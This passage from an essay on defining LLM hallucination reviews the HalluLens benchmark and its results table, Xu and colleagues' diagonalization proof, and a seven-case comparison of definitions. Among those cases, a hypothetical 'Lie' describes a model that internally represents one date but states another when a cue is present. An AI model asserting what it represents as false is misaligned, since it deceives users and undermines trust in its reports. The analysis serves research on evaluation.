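The first test uses Wikipedia, which Bang and colleagues assume is in the training data of most advanced models. Software picks sections from good-quality articles, and a language model writes 5,000 short questions that those sections answer. The model writes new questions for each evaluation so developers can't train on them. A judge model marks each answer, and answers it can't verify count as hallucinations. A second test asks for longer answers and checks each claim against only Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues left out web search because it could turn up facts newer than the training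 data.

The other substitute is a set of things that don't exist, which no training data could describe. Software combines parts of real species and medicine names to make new names, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", and checks that they are missing from a database. Language models also invent businesses, events and products, and a web search for them finds nothing. Any information a model gives about these things counts as a hallucination.

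Bang and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024 or earlier. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Declined Wikipedia questions | Wrong when it answered | Right, of all questions | Accepted things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 6.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 19.0% | 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 17.3% | 86.4% |

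GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of the mixed species and medicine names, but only 18.7% of the invented businesses, events and products.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) credits HalluLens with making its assumption about training data "a documented approximation rather than an implicit one". That is fair, but the Wikipedia test still measures factual accuracy on questions the model probably had a chance to learn about, rather than what the definition describes. Suppose a model names the wrong flautist on an album because a fan site in its training data does. Under the definition, this isn't a hallucination, but the test counts it as one because Wikipedia names someone else.

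In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues consider a similar definition, under which a hallucination is text that neither the training data nor the prompt supports. They point out that their lower bound on errors also applies to hallucinations in this sense, because they assume error-free training data, which can't support a falsehood. Even under that assumption, a true statement that lacks support is a hallucination by this definition but not an error. Real training data contain many errors, so a false statement can also have support and not count as a hallucination.

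### Disagreement with a computable truth

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, ask whether anyone could eliminate hallucination completely. Defining correctness in the real world is an unsolved problem, so they define hallucination in a formal world instead. A function is computable if some program can work out its value for any input in a finite time. The definition has three parts:

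- The *ground truth* f is a computable function that gives each input s exactly one correct output, f(s).
- The *model* h is a program that always produces an output. After training on i examples of inputs with their correct outputs, it is in state h^[i].
- The model *hallucinates* with respect to f if, for every i, there is at least one input s for which h^[i](s) ≠ f(s).

This definition makes hallucination a property of a model rather than of an individual answer. A model hallucinates if, however much it is trained, it still gets at least one output wrong. Its confidence doesn't matter. Since each input has only one correct output, "1871" and "It opened in 1871" can't both be right answers to the same question. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) removes this restriction by allowing several acceptable outputs, and proves a similar theorem.

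The proof uses diagonalization, a technique that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. List the models, with every training state as a separate entry. The list can be infinite, as long as a program can generate it.
2. Number all the possible questions as well.
3. Run model 0 on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on.
4. Define the correct answer to each question as something different from what that model gave.

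Here is the start of such a list, with numbers as answers. The correct answer is always the bold answer plus 1.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 7 | **3** |
| Correct answer, f | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Model 2 answers question 0 correctly but fails on question 2. Every model on the list fails on at least one question, however long the list is. The function f is computable, because a program can find the answer to question 50 by running model 50 on it and adding 1. But f can't be on the list, because it would then have to give an answer different from its own.

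Xu and colleagues apply this to all existing language models, which they say belong to a list of this kind because the models' running time is limited. They then strengthen the result by requiring the correct answer to each question to differ from the answers of every model up to that number. For example, the correct answer to question 2 must differ from the answers of models 0, 1 and 2 (here 1, 9 and 3). Model 2 is then wrong on every question from number 2 onwards, and every other model likewise fails on infinitely many inputs. In the final theorem, they list only the training states of any single model and show that there is a function on which all of those states fail.

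### What the theorem leaves open

The proof defines the correct answers after the models have answered, whereas a ferry timetable doesn't depend on the models' answers. For any list of models, there is a function that every model on the list gets wrong on at least one input, but that function may have no practical use. And for any particular computable function f, the program that computes f never makes a mistake.

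Xu and colleagues extend their result to real models by arguing that the formal world is part of the real one. This is the weakest step in their argument. By the same reasoning, a pocket calculator hallucinates, because one can define a function that differs from whatever the calculator displays.

The paper's list of specific hard problems is better evidence of a real limit. For example, no model whose running time grows only as a power of n can print every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, because there are 2^n of them, which is over a billion when n = 30. Nobody designed this problem to make the models fail. But a model that declines to print all the strings hasn't said anything false.

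The theorem also gives no error rate for real questions. A model that is wrong only on questions 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on fails infinitely often but makes only seven mistakes in the first million questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the proof and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", which doesn't follow. It acknowledges that the proof needs a truth function from outside the list of models. The title of the 2025 paper that allows several acceptable outputs claims almost the opposite, that hallucinations can be rare enough to ignore. Kalai and colleagues' theorem does give an error rate, but for models that have only learned to predict text.

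Abstention causes a different problem. Read literally, the formal definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f(s) is something else. But Xu and colleagues also write that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they restrict their practical conclusion to models that eventually answer some question outside their training data. They argue that such a model will hallucinate "in some formal world", which means only that one can define a truth that makes its answer wrong. A model that answers only when it can look something up need never assert an actual falsehood. Xu and colleagues say that their final theorem doesn't cover models that get extra information from databases or search engines.

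Later summaries tend to omit these limits. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, takes the theorem to confirm that current and future models "will always exhibit some form of hallucination", and recommends human checks and external sources. The advice is sensible, but the support for it comes from the errors models actually make rather than from the theorem.

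### Seven cases

The cases below are mostly familiar from earlier sections. In each one, the model states the claim flatly.

- *Invented case:* "Varghese" is a real decision. Assume that the model confirms this whenever anyone asks.
- *Misconception:* Humans use only 10% of their brains. The model repeats this every time.
- *Varying answer:* A bicycle costs £3 on the ferry. This is correct, but four samples in ten give £5.
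- *Correction:* The crossing takes 55 minutes. This is correct, but the model first said 35.
- *Faithful summary:* The election was in 2015. The article that the model is summarizing gives this year, but the election was in 2016.
- *Lucky guess:* A stranger's birthday is 12 October. This is correct, but the model had no information and other samples give other dates.
- *Lie:* The lighthouse opened in 1874. The model's internal state represents the date as 1871, and it gives that date when nobody mentions the mugs.

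"Yes" means the claim is a hallucination or, for Farquhar and colleagues, a confabulation. When a definition needs a reference, the table uses the one that suits the question, such as the timetable for the ferry and the article for the summary. The model's other statements include its other samples. Xu and colleagues' definition applies to whole models, so their column shows only whether this one output differs from f, assuming that f follows the same references and that wording doesn't matter.

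| Case | Plain falsity | Bang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | "Both" reading | "Either" reading | Liu and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| Misconception | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Varying answer | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Correction | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
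| Faithful summary | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Lucky guess | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Liu and colleagues' definition gives a reasonable verdict in every row, but the table supplies a suitable reference each time, and choosing that reference was the hard part of the Sherlock Holmes example. The column for Xu and colleagues matches only because the table also supplies a suitable f in each row.

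Under the "both" reading, the invented case isn't a hallucination because the model never contradicts itself about it. Farquhar and colleagues' definition of confabulation requires an answer to be arbitrary as well as wrong, so the classification depends on what the model is asked. The model always gives the same answer when asked whether "Varghese" is real, so that answer isn't a confabulation. But when asked for a precedent, it may invent a different case each time, which would make "Varghese" an arbitrary choice and therefore a confabulation. Applying this definition requires sampling the model's answers repeatedly as well as checking legal records.

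Anyone who knows some neuroscience can tell that the misconception is false. Bang and colleagues' definition doesn't count it as a hallucination because web pages in the training data make the same claim, so an evaluator has to know what the training data contains. The "both" reading and Farquhar and colleagues' definition don't count it either, because the model always makes the same claim.

Only the "either" reading condemns the varying answer and the correction, since it alone treats disagreement with the model's other statements as sufficient.

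Only the plain falsity definition, which ignores what the user asked for, counts the summary as a hallucination. To apply it, an evaluator has to find out when the election took place, while the other definitions require only reading the article.

Under Bang and colleagues' definition, the lucky guess is a hallucination because nothing in the training data supports the date. This is arguably the right judgment of how the model got its answer, but proving it would mean searching all the training data for one birthday. Their own tests would miss the guess, because the Wikipedia test marks right answers as right and the other test covers only things that don't exist. The "either" reading also counts the guess as a hallucination, because the samples disagree. For the same reason, it can't distinguish the guess from the bicycle fare, which the model mostly gets right.

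Farquhar and colleagues deliberately exclude the lie, but it is a hallucination under the definitions in the other six columns. An honest mistake about the date would also be a hallucination under those six, as long as the samples varied and no training text gave 1874. Under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, that mistake would be a confabulation. The lie would not count under Liu and colleagues' informal description of hallucination as inaccurate world modelling, since the model's picture of the lighthouse was accurate.
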